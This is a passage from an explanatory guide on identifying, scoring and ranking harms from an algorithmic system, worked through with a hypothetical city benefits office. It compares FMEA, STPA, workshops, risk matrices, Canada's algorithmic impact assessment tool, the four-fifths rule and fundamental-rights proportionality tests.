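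The main reason to use a merged collection is that individual taxonomies leave out many risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, found that the documents they reviewed covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covered 19. A team that relied on one published taxonomy could therefore easily miss two thirds of the subdomains.

The number of entries in a category is a poor guide to its importance. The researchers recorded risks as the original documents presented them, so similar risks appear more than once in different words. About 5% of the 1,612 entries in the 2025 edition concern leaking or inferring sensitive information. Only 1% concern unequal performance across groups, though this may well be the more serious problem for a model that chooses whom to check.

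Taxonomies are also so general that they hide local harms. None of the 24 subdomains covers delayed payments, and several describe hazards, such as a lack of transparency, without describing how people would be harmed. The team can partly correct this with a second list organized by type of harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, which MIT uses to rate reported incidents, has 13 types, including financial loss and psychological harm. Combining "unequal performance" with "financial loss" might produce the entry "people with irregular work pay late fees more often than others because the model wrongly selects them more often". Somebody still has to know that the office withholds payment during a check, because neither list contains that fact.

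### Failure mode analysis

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the system's parts. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949, and aircraft and car makers later adopted it. The team lists every component and its function. For each component, the team asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what would happen next, and whether anybody would notice. The result is a table of failures and effects, which engineers usually then rank numerically.

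For the benefits office, part of the table might look like this:

| Component | How it could fail | Effect on an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of data from the form | It drops a decimal point, so a rent of 650.00 euros becomes 65,000 | A correct application gets a high score and a check |
| Record of earlier claims | It merges two people with the same name and date of birth | The office checks somebody because of a stranger's history |
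| Model | It still follows patterns from before a change in the rent rules | Many correct applications get high scores at once |
| Weekly list | It includes files that caseworkers have already cleared | A household waits through a second check |
| Payment hold | It stays on after the caseworker closes the check | The household gets no money even though the check found nothing |

Each of these entries identifies something a person can repair, and most suggest a test, such as closing 20 dummy checks to see whether the holds come off. The stuck hold is probably the worst of them, and a team that assessed only the model would have missed it because it has nothing to do with AI.

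FMEA has trouble identifying harms that do not begin with a failure. For example, a flawless application can score 94 even when nothing malfunctions. The method also usually considers one failure at a time, although a merged record might do little harm unless the hold also stays in place. The team can list only the components it knows about, so a complete list is difficult to make when the software company built most of them.

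### Looking for unsafe control actions

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is designed to identify accidents that can happen even when every part works as specified. Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, developed it from the idea that safety depends on how people and machines control a process together. The analysis has four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The team decides which outcomes it wants to prevent (losses) and which states of the system could lead to them (hazards). The office might choose three losses: a household loses its home, somebody receives less than they are entitled to, or the city pays money it does not owe. A household without income when its rent is due would be a hazard.

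The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. At the office, managers set the size of the list and the rule for withholding payment. The software lists files. Caseworkers remove files, request documents and release payments. Managers learn how many errors the checks found, but nobody tells them what happened to households while their payments were withheld, and this missing feedback is itself a finding.

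**Unsafe control actions.** For each action, the team asks about four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. Applied to withholding a payment, they give:

- *Taking the action does harm.* The office withholds money from a family with no savings, three days before the rent is due.
- *Not taking it does harm.* The office pays a claim with a large honest error, and a year later the family owes 3,000 euros that it has already spent.
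- *The timing is wrong.* The hold starts when the software lists the file, but a caseworker first opens it nine days later.
- *It lasts too long or ends too soon.* An applicant in hospital can't send payslips, so the hold continues for months.

Finally, the team writes **loss scenarios**, which explain why each unsafe action might occur. For example, a tenth of new applications go on the list, however many people apply. In a normal week, that is about 38 of 385. If a large factory closes and applications double, 77 files go on the list, but the number of caseworkers stays the same. Even if the model and the caseworkers do exactly what the plan asks, checks that used to take four weeks would take six or seven, just when many people have lost their wages.

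Teams using FMEA and STPA would find some of the same harms. Both would find the hold that stays on after a check, since STPA covers actions that last too long. But a team using STPA might never find the merged records unless it asked why one particular file got onto the list. A team using FMEA would be unlikely to find the surge in applications or the 3,000-euro debt, because both can happen without a broken component. Including the debt also helps balance a list that would otherwise consist almost entirely of reasons not to check people.

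STPA depends heavily on its first step, which is to list the losses to prevent. If managers had listed only overpayment, the procedure would have identified only ways the city could lose money. A person may feel humiliated when the office asks for bank statements, even if the request is justified and well timed, and this is hard to express as an unsafe control action unless somebody has listed humiliation as a loss. The diagram can also be wrong, because people tend to draw the official process and leave out the workarounds.

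### Scenarios and workshops

In *scenario writing*, the team picks an applicant whose life differs from the typical case and writes down what happens from the application onwards. At each point, the team asks what the person would do and what could go wrong, then turns the story into entries for the list. This takes an afternoon and needs no technical knowledge, but people who have never claimed benefits will mostly write about applicants they can easily imagine.

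The usual remedy is to bring in people who know the situation first-hand. In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a detailed design for doing this for England's National Health Service (NHS). It was meant for teams that wanted to build AI systems using a planned national collection of medical images. A team would first write an account of what its system was for and how it could help or harm people. It would then present the project at a workshop, where patients and members of the public would question the team and discuss possible harms and benefits. The team would then revise its account, and a committee would consider the result when deciding whether to grant access to the images. The Institute also wanted the assessments published and kept up to date.

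The committee may be the most valuable part of this design, because a team that ignored a patient's objection would have to explain itself to people who could refuse it the data. The team also looks for harms on its own before it meets the public, so that the two groups don't spend the workshop on harms any competent developer could have found. But patients respond to the system as the team describes it, so they will list few harms if the description is reassuring.

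The benefits office could run a similar workshop with former applicants, a debt adviser and a women's shelter worker. They would need a one-page description of the list, a copy of the letter asking for documents, and two or three stories to start from. Suppose the shelter worker reads the letter and points out that some of her clients have fled a violent partner who still has the lease. To get the lease, a client would have to contact him, and he might learn where she now lives. Nothing fails in this story, and the office asks for the lease at the proper time. Someone using STPA could in principle have found this harm, but would have needed to know about it already to include it in the analysis.

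Current applicants may be afraid to criticise the office that decides their payment, so an outside group should run the workshop and keep names off the record. The office should pay people for their time, but may first have to make sure that the fee doesn't count as income and reduce their benefits. The workshop will still miss people who don't have a free afternoon or don't feel able to speak, so the office could send a debt adviser to interview some of them.

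### Comparing methods, and asking a language model

Engineers have compared FMEA and STPA on the same systems. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied both to a car's collision-avoidance system and found broadly similar types of hazard, though FMEA found more component failures and STPA more software errors. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues (2023) applied both to systems that generate images from text. Both methods revealed social and ethical harms, although neither was designed to, and many of these harms came from interactions and working processes outside the model. The results of such case studies depend heavily on the analysts, so they are better evidence that the methods complement each other than that one is superior.

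No such comparison shows how many harms both methods missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and software engineers have borrowed their solution to estimate how many defects remain in a program. Two teams search separately and compare their lists. If one team finds *a* harms, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

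Suppose the office's first team finds 24 harms and its second finds 20, with 12 in common. The second team found half of the first team's harms, so its 20 are probably about half of all the harms, which puts the total at about 40. The two lists contain 32 different harms, so about eight are still missing.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every harm is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious harms, which makes *m* too large and the estimate too low. If one team uses FMEA and the other holds a workshop, the estimate can instead be too high, because the teams look in different places and find fewer of the same harms. The estimate is still useful as a warning. If two teams using the same method share only three harms out of twenty, neither should stop searching.

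Language models make it easy to produce another list of possible harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca et al., 2023) gave crowd workers and a language model short stories in which an AI system behaves badly towards a particular kind of person, and asked them to describe the harm that follows. The two sources together gave more varied examples than either did alone. The model is long out of date, and a current one would probably do better. But nobody had a full list of the true harms to check the results against, so the study couldn't show how complete they were.

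The office could run its own test of a language model, using the harms it has already found. Suppose it has found 40, and the model, given the plan, produces 120 entries. After caseworkers merge entries that describe the same harm, 45 remain, and 26 of them match harms on the office's list. The model has then found 65% of the known harms and missed 14, and 75 of its 120 entries were duplicates. Caseworkers would have to decide which of the 19 unmatched harms are plausible, but even two or three would justify an hour of somebody's time.

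A team should search for harms itself before asking a language model what is missing, for much the same reason that a caseworker should read a file before seeing its score. If the team starts with a model's fluent list of 45 harms, it may feel that it has finished. The team should also be wary when two language models agree, because they may have learned from much the same documents and share the same gaps.

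### How the format affects readers

A list of harms has little effect if decision-makers cannot understand it. Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page card that summarises an assessment, and compared it with a conventional report that gave the same content in more detail. Their 235 American participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 people chosen to resemble the US population by age, sex and race. Each participant wrote two emails, one using a card and one using a report, to argue for or against a supermarket's AI system. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park.

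Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had used. Emails written with the card scored higher in every group, and people also wrote them faster.

| Group | Rating with report | Rating with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
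| General public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

In the general public group, 70% preferred the card, compared with 58% of developers and 58% of compliance experts. Some participants found the card too simple, and one developer suspected that something might be missing from the big picture.

The difference in ratings is large, but the scoring probably favoured the card. An email earned top marks if it gave varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and mitigations, and the card is organised under much the same headings. The study also did not test whether readers noticed a harm that the assessment had left out, which matters more at this stage of the work. The card's neat layout might even make such an omission harder to see. The benefits office could give its council members the card and its workshop the full list, with space at the bottom for additions.

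### Harms that stay off the list

Some harms arise only when several systems act on the same person. For example, a benefits office delays a tenant's payment, so she pays her rent late. Her landlord reports this to a credit agency, which lowers her score. When she next applies for a home, the landlord's software rejects her. Each organisation could assess its own system thoroughly and find only a minor harm.

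Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a similar problem within a single product whose components different companies control. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. One component retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a crisis, and the exchange ends with a formal report to his employer. Each company typically sees and controls only its own component, so Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine the interactions between components as well as the components themselves. They give examples and do not measure how often the problem occurs, but their argument is convincing for any assessment that examines components one at a time.

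Incident records do not fill this gap either. The MIT harm scale rates incidents one at a time, so it misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, as the MIT AI Risk Repository acknowledges. A single late fee would hardly count as an incident. The benefits office could ask a debt adviser which other organisations react when a client's payment is late, and add those reactions to the list. Although the office could do little about the credit agency's model, it could stop causing the late payments.

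There are also harms that nobody thinks of before the system is in use. ISO/IEC 42005 seems to allow for this. The tracked changes in its draft include both "actual and potential impacts" and "actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts" as the heading of the relevant clause, and the published standard uses the second. Asking organisations to consider reasonably foreseeable impacts is fairer than asking them to consider all potential ones, although it also gives careless organisations an excuse. The draft advises organisations to consider a new assessment when the system, its data, its users or its surroundings change. If an organisation plans to make the change itself, the draft advises doing the assessment first.

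The office can also look for harms it did not foresee. NIST asks organisations to have staff and procedures for collecting feedback about unanticipated effects. A month after each check, the office could telephone a random sample of the households and ask how the wait had affected them. It would probably learn more from fifty calls than from another meeting about what might happen, but the calls would help only if somebody had the authority to suspend the list when the answers were bad.

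Most workshops with affected people also lack that authority. An organisation can invite applicants, write down everything they say and go ahead with the original plan. It then has a longer list of harms and can claim that it consulted the public, while the participants have given up an afternoon without changing the plan and may not come again. NIST suggests that organisations document how they took people's views into account, which makes it harder to ignore those views quietly but does not oblige anyone to act on them.

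The benefits office should hold its workshop before it signs the contract, while it can still change the letter, the hold or the size of the list. It could then publish a reply to each harm participants raised, saying what it changed or why it changed nothing. If the shelter worker's point leads the office to accept another proof of address instead of the lease, that change will protect some of her clients whatever the city decides about the model.

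## Scoring and ranking the risks

The benefits office has about 40 possible harms on its list and can't deal with them all at once. Most organisations decide where to start by scoring each harm and ranking the results.

### Likelihood times severity

When an organisation knows how likely a loss is and how large it would be, it can multiply the two to get the *expected loss*. For example, a 10% chance of losing 5,000 euros in a year gives an expected loss of 500 euros a year. Organisations that lack such figures often score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, usually with colours marking the low, medium and high scores.

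Suppose the office uses these scales:

| Points | Likelihood in one year | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under 500 euros |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | 500 to 5,000 euros |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | 5,000 to 50,000 euros |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | 50,000 to 500,000 euros |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over 500,000 euros |

The office then scores two risks. The first is a 1% chance that somebody leaks the applicants' bank statements, which would cost 1,000,000 euros. The second is a 40% chance of a printing fault that makes the office send a batch of letters twice, which would cost 1,000 euros. The leak scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the printing fault scores 3 × 2 = 6, so the office would fix the printer first. But the expected loss from the leak is 10,000 euros, 25 times the 400 euros expected from the printing fault.

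The ranking goes wrong because the points show only the order of the categories, but multiplication treats them as amounts. Five points for severity count two and a half times as much as two points, but here the loss is a thousand times larger. The office could reduce the problem by making every step on both scales a factor of ten and adding the points instead of multiplying them. This works because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. The base-10 logarithms of 1,000,000 and 1% are 6 and −2, which add up to 4. For the printing fault, 3 and −0.4 add up to 2.6. The difference of 1.4 corresponds to a factor of about 25, which is the correct ratio between the two expected losses.

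Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such errors are a general problem. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Many pairs get the same score. For example, on the scales above, a 6% chance of losing 600 euros and a 19% chance of losing 4,900 euros both score 4, although their expected losses are 36 and 931 euros.

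Matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. Cox found that they can then be "worse than useless", meaning that choosing at random would lead to better decisions. The leak and the printing fault follow this pattern, as do many of the harms that worry public offices. Cox also argued that organisations cannot use the categories to allocate money effectively, partly because a colour does not show what a remedy costs. The office might spend heavily to make a red risk slightly less likely, when it could remove a yellow one by rewording a letter.

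### Priority numbers

Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis often rank failures with a *risk priority number*. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings.

| Failure at the benefits office | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment hold stays on after a check | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
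| The software drops a decimal point from the rent | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |

The office would deal with the decimal point first, although the stuck hold leaves a household with no money. The matrix has the same fault, and adding a third rating makes it worse. Moving the detection rating from 3 to 6 doubles the priority number, but nobody has shown that the failure is twice as hard to detect. The scale from 1 to 1,000 also looks finer than it is, because only 120 different products are possible. In 2019, American and German car industry associations replaced the priority number in their joint handbook with a table that puts severity first. The benefits office could similarly review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its other ratings.

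### The defence of matrices

Practitioners have a reasonable reply to these criticisms. Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. But he points out that they keep a workshop focused and promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a reply to Cox and other critics, he mostly agrees with their findings but thinks they study the matrix in isolation, whereas in practice people also use other information to make the decision.

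This defence works best if the participants keep the discussion and don't rely on the number. Suppose a manager gives a delayed payment a severity score of 2, and the shelter worker from the office's workshop gives it 5. The manager may be thinking of a late phone bill and the shelter worker of a client who has just fled her home. Compromising on 3.5 would hide the exercise's most useful finding, that the delay affects two groups very differently, so they should split the entry into one for each group.

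Many standards endorse scoring methods, but popularity is poor evidence that the methods rank risks well. Cox noted that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) summarises a related criticism by the writer Douglas Hubbard that the scores and weights can be highly subjective, even though thousands of people hold certificates in the methods.

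### Canada's questionnaire

Canada scores whole systems instead of individual harms. Before a federal department uses an automated system to make or support a decision about a client, it must complete an *algorithmic impact assessment* (AIA), a questionnaire that produces a score and one of four impact levels. As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page lists 65 risk questions in six areas.

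| Area | Examples of what the department is asked | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automation, public scrutiny, groups served | 22 | 13% |
| System | Who developed it, who is accountable for it | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | Trade secrecy, whether it is hard to explain | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | Type of decision, such as social assistance or licensing | 8 | 5% |
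| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last | 52 | 31% |
| Data | Personal information, its source and its security | 55 | 33% |

The department adds up its points to get the *raw impact score*, out of 169. A further 41 questions produce a *mitigation score*, with up to 10 points for consultations and 67 for other safeguards, such as audit trails, bias checks and a way to challenge decisions. The department deducts 15% from the raw score only if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum of 77. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV for 76% or more.

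The level determines the department's duties. The table below lists some of them from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The review requirement comes from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
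| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Explanation | General, published | Also to each client refused a benefit | Also to each client refused a benefit | Also to each client refused a benefit |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person | A person |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | Treasury Board |

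The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government* page. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule that a person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV. The draft proposed extending notice to Level I and requiring an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II.

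A fixed questionnaire has advantages over a matrix. Every department answers the same questions, the points are public, and officials cannot quietly drop a topic that embarrasses them. But the points still depend on judgment. Two officials who oversee the tool told Kaye that the Secretariat sets them by judging how significant each question is compared with the others (*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, August 2024). The data questions now carry slightly more weight than the impact questions.

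Adding the points also lets a low score in one area make up for a high score in another. Suppose a system received every available point for its project, decision and impact, and none in the other three areas. Its score would be 82 out of 169, or 48.5%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real system would score exactly this way, since almost all get some points for data. Still, a system with a very severe effect on people can stay at Level II if it is simple and uses little personal information, and software could then make the final decision. A rule that any answer of "very high impact" leads to at least Level III would fix this without changing the points. The office's matrix multiplies instead of adding, and it kept the catastrophic leak near the bottom because the leak's likelihood was 1.

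Departments that do not know an answer are told to select the lowest-scoring option. This seems like a mistake, because a department that has never investigated a danger can then get a lower score than one that has found it. NIST's guidance, by contrast, suggests considering a "no-go" when risks are too difficult to map.

### One point of mitigation

The Canadian tool is free to reuse, so the benefits office could try it. Suppose the office gets a raw score of 90 and a mitigation score of 61 out of 77. The raw score is 53.3% of the maximum, which is Level III. The mitigation score is 79.2% of its maximum, so the office gets no deduction from its raw score.

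The office then adds one safeguard worth a single point, such as a log of the files that caseworkers remove from the list. Its mitigation score rises to 62, or 80.5%, so it can now deduct 15% from the raw score. This leaves 90 × 0.85 = 76.5 points, or 45.3%. The system drops to Level II, although the model and the applicants' waiting time haven't changed. In a Canadian department, a person would no longer have to make the final decision and the deputy head would no longer have to approve the system.

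The 62nd point of mitigation would move any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and any system with a raw score from 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. The first 61 points have no effect on the level, so a department with 20 points could double its mitigation score and still get the same result.

The Secretariat limited the effect of mitigation. A system with the maximum raw score would still score 85%, which is Level IV, however many safeguards it had. The safeguards that the directive requires at a given level also don't lower that level unless the department completes a new assessment. A gradual deduction would keep these limits and remove the jump. For example, the Secretariat could deduct 0.2% of the raw score for each mitigation point, up to about 15%.

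### A published assessment

Canada's employment department used the tool for a model that predicts whether recalculating a person's unemployment benefit would raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. Officers recalculate the benefit when new information about a claim arrives. This produces around 300,000 work items a year, and produced more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department closes the items it expects to change nothing, so that officers can work on the rest.

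Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model show a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The maximums were lower then, at 126 and 46, according to a superseded version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. The raw score was therefore 23.8% of the maximum, which made the system Level I. The mitigation score was 63% of the maximum, too low for a deduction.

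Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 points. The department answered "little to no impact" for rights, for equality and dignity, for health, and for economic interests, and received one point for each. It justified its answers on rights and on dignity with the same passage about reducing the backlog, which addresses neither question. It also stated that the algorithm would not be difficult to explain, but later stated that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions when required.

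An outside reviewer would probably have noticed this. The Canadian guide tells reviewers to check the answers first and to pause the review until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. But Level I systems don't require a review, so a department whose mistakes push a system down to Level I can skip the step most likely to catch them.

The system was also close to the Level II boundary. The same official had filled in an earlier assessment for a closely related model, which the department used once to sort old claims. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that model show only 27 points but a result of Level II, presumably because the older questionnaire had fewer questions and a lower maximum. In that assessment, the official answered yes to whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which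 added three points. In the later one, the official answered no. If a yes had still been worth three points, the later system would have scored 33, or 26.2%, and reached Level II. The department would then have needed an expert review and a notice to claimants. The two models were not identical and public interest may have faded, but the answer was debatable, and both requirements depended on it.

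The earlier assessment also contains better evidence than its score. It estimates that about 10% of recalculations change the benefit, and that the model identifies unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. A department that closed every item unread would also be right about 90% of the time, so the accuracy figure means little unless the department measured something narrower. When the model misses a benefit increase, the assessment estimates that the claimant loses 300 dollars at the median and 900 dollars on average. The average is higher because a few people lose much more than the rest, which a single point for "little to no impact" doesn't show. The department did have officers spot-check a random sample of the claims expected not to change, and it recalculates a claim if the claimant asks about it.

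### Scores from measured outcomes

Once a system has been running for a while, its owner can measure its effects on people instead of estimating them. The best-known measure is the *four-fifths rule*, which US authorities use to look for discrimination in hiring. An investigator calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who are hired or advanced, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If this *impact ratio* is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, the result counts as *adverse impact*, which justifies a closer look but does not prove discrimination.

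The usual significance test is

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of both groups combined. The difference is significant if *z* is at least 1.96 in either direction. Suppose an employer selects 58 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another. The impact ratio is 0.78, but *z* is only 1.84, so chance could explain the gap. With 116 of 200 and 90 of 200, the ratio is the same but *z* is 2.60, and the employer has a problem.

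Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied the rule to about 4.2 million job applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company pymetrics screened these applications between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks, and a model for each position then either recommended them or did not. A person was unlikely to consider an applicant who was not recommended.

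With all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same reassuring conclusion from pooled data.

Pooling results across jobs can hide large differences in selection rates. For example, an employer might have two jobs, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants, and select 80 men and 40 women for the first job, and 40 men and 80 women for the second. The pooled selection rate is 60% for both sexes, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 1, although it is only 0.5 for each job.

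When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group for each of these positions, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants.

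Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some gaps by chance, so the researchers corrected these figures to limit the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6% of positions. The main weakness is that about 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers think this makes their count too low, since they had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who stated it. The study also did not examine whether the games predict job performance.

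Testing each position separately still misses harm that builds up across employers. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the models' decisions were independent. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant rejected by one was also rejected by the other.

New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and its guidance describes audits using data a vendor has pooled from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately instead, and their results strongly support this.

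The benefits office would also have to decide which outcome to count. Suppose that over a year the weekly list includes 1,000 of the 5,000 applicants with irregular work and 1,000 of the 15,000 other applicants. The software keeps 80% of the first group and 93.3% of the second off the list, so the impact ratio is 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule. But applicants with irregular work are three times as likely to be listed, at 20% against 6.7%. The rule was designed for something people want, such as a job, and it can miss large differences in a burden that falls on few people. The office should compare the rates at which it checks people in each group. It should then use the random draw to compare the rates for flawless applications only, in case one group does make more mistakes.

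### Whether assessors agree

If two careful people would give the same harm very different scores, the ranking depends on who does the assessment. Cox concluded that severity categories cannot be objective when consequences are uncertain, and that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Cox's argument is about how the categories work, so it does not show how often assessors disagree in practice.

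Canada's experience suggests that the quality of an assessment depends partly on who does it. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials Kaye interviewed, said the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. IT departments often ran the early ones, and he suggested that technical specialists may be ill-equipped to judge legal and social effects. By August 2024, departments had published 22 assessments, almost half of them for the immigration department, which uses some of its systems to triage applications.

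People can disagree about the answer even when a question is clear. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) include a question about the proportion of clients the department will apply the system to. At the benefits office, a manager might choose "0 to 25%" because a tenth of applications go on the list, while a data analyst might choose "100%" because the model scores everyone. The manager might also call a delayed payment "reversible" because the office eventually pays it, while a debt adviser might call it "difficult to reverse" because a tenant could lose her home.

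The office can measure disagreement cheaply by having two people rate the same harms without consulting each other. Suppose each of them sorts 50 harms into 40 low and 10 high, and they agree on 40 of the 50. That is 80%, which sounds good. But two people who each picked ten harms at random would agree 68% of the time, because most harms are low. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

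(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

An agreement score of 0.375 is rather weak, since perfect agreement would give 1. Each assessor rated ten harms high, but only five of these were the same. The assessors should discuss the ten harms that only one of them rated high before anyone relies on the ranking. They should also write an example next to each point on the scale, such as "severity 5: a household loses its home".

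### Ranges instead of single scores

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing points with ranges of real quantities and with probability distributions, to keep the uncertainty visible throughout the analysis. A rough range is often enough, despite the usual objection that nobody knows the numbers. The office may not know whether the yearly chance of a leak is exactly 1%, but the leak outranks the printing fault as long as that chance is above 0.04%, since 0.04% of 1,000,000 euros is 400 euros. If the office's security staff put the chance between 0.1% and 3%, the leak ranks first across that whole range.

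Ranges can also show what to find out next. Suppose the office checks 1,000 flawless applications a year and compares two harms that follow from the delay:

- Between 100 and 300 households pay a late fee of 20 to 60 euros. The total is between 2,000 and 18,000 euros.
- Between 1 and 10 households lose their home, at a cost of 10,000 to 30,000 euros each. The total is between 10,000 and 300,000 euros.

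These totals overlap, but their extremes assume that every quantity is at its lowest or highest at once, which is unlikely. The office could instead treat each original range as 90% likely to contain the true value, and run a simulation that draws a value for each quantity thousands of times. If the quantities are independent and follow a skewed (log-normal) distribution, 90% of the totals fall between about 3,000 and 13,000 euros for the late fees, and between about 15,000 and 196,000 euros for the lost homes. The lost homes therefore clearly rank first. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the number of evictions, so a few calls to debt advisers and the housing court would improve the estimate more than another scoring meeting would.

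The ranges in a simulation are still people's judgements, and people tend to make them too narrow. Like a matrix, a simulation can make a bad guess look precise. It can also lead an office to put a monetary value on harms that don't have one. An eviction harms a family in more than financial ways, and there are good reasons to think that violations of rights should not go into a sum at all. An expected loss also counts every euro equally, although losing a euro matters more to a household without savings than to the city.

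The office can avoid some of this by leaving the estimates in their original units. The city council can understand without a combined score that one to ten households may lose their homes each year under the plan, and that paying applicants during the check would prevent most of those evictions.

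## Assessing effects on fundamental rights

Suppose the weekly list saves the city 1,000,000 euros a year, or five euros for each of its 200,000 residents. Suppose also that ten households lose their homes because of it, at a cost of 30,000 euros each. A calculation of expected losses would show a net gain of 700,000 euros. An assessment of fundamental rights needs more than this total, because each household has rights of its own. The office has to justify what it does to those ten households, and a small gain for everyone else is not a justification.

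The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights lists rights that include privacy, data protection, equal treatment, and social assistance under the conditions set by national law. Authorities may limit most of these rights, but they may never limit a few, such as the right not to be tortured. Any limitation must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, and serve a genuine public aim. It must also be *necessary*, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well, and *proportionate*, meaning that the aim is important enough to justify the interference.

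Assessing proportionality still involves weighing benefits to the public. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* distinguishes this from a pure comparison of risks and benefits, which puts economic interests on the same level as rights and trades one against the other. Its author, Alessandro Mantelero, notes that the AI Act generally tolerates some risks that remain high after mitigation, but argues that this tolerance cannot extend to high risks to fundamental rights.

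### The test at the benefits office

The office plans to select people by profile and withhold their money during the check. It has to justify each measure separately, because one may be lawful when the other isn't.

Profiling applicants and withholding their payments both need a legal basis. A statute that lets the office "verify claims" probably covers a caseworker who asks for a payslip. It is less clear that the statute covers software that profiles all 20,000 applicants, or that it lets the office pay nothing for four weeks. The public aim is much easier to establish. Preventing overpayments protects both the city's budget and applicants who would otherwise have to repay the money.

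If half of the files the model lists contain errors, compared with three in ten of the files checked today, the model clearly helps the office find errors. The office then has to ask whether it needs all the information the model uses. If removing postcodes lowered the share of listed files with errors from 50% to 49%, the office would find 20 fewer errors in its 2,000 checks a year. That is a weak reason to keep using postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity or poverty.

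The hold is harder to defend. Suppose the average error would lead to an overpayment of 150 euros during the four weeks, and the office could later recover 80% of it. Paying everyone during the check would then cost the city 1,000 × 150 × 0.2 = 30,000 euros a year, and 1,000 households with correct forms would no longer have to wait. The hold therefore saves the city 30 euros for each household that waits without having made a mistake.

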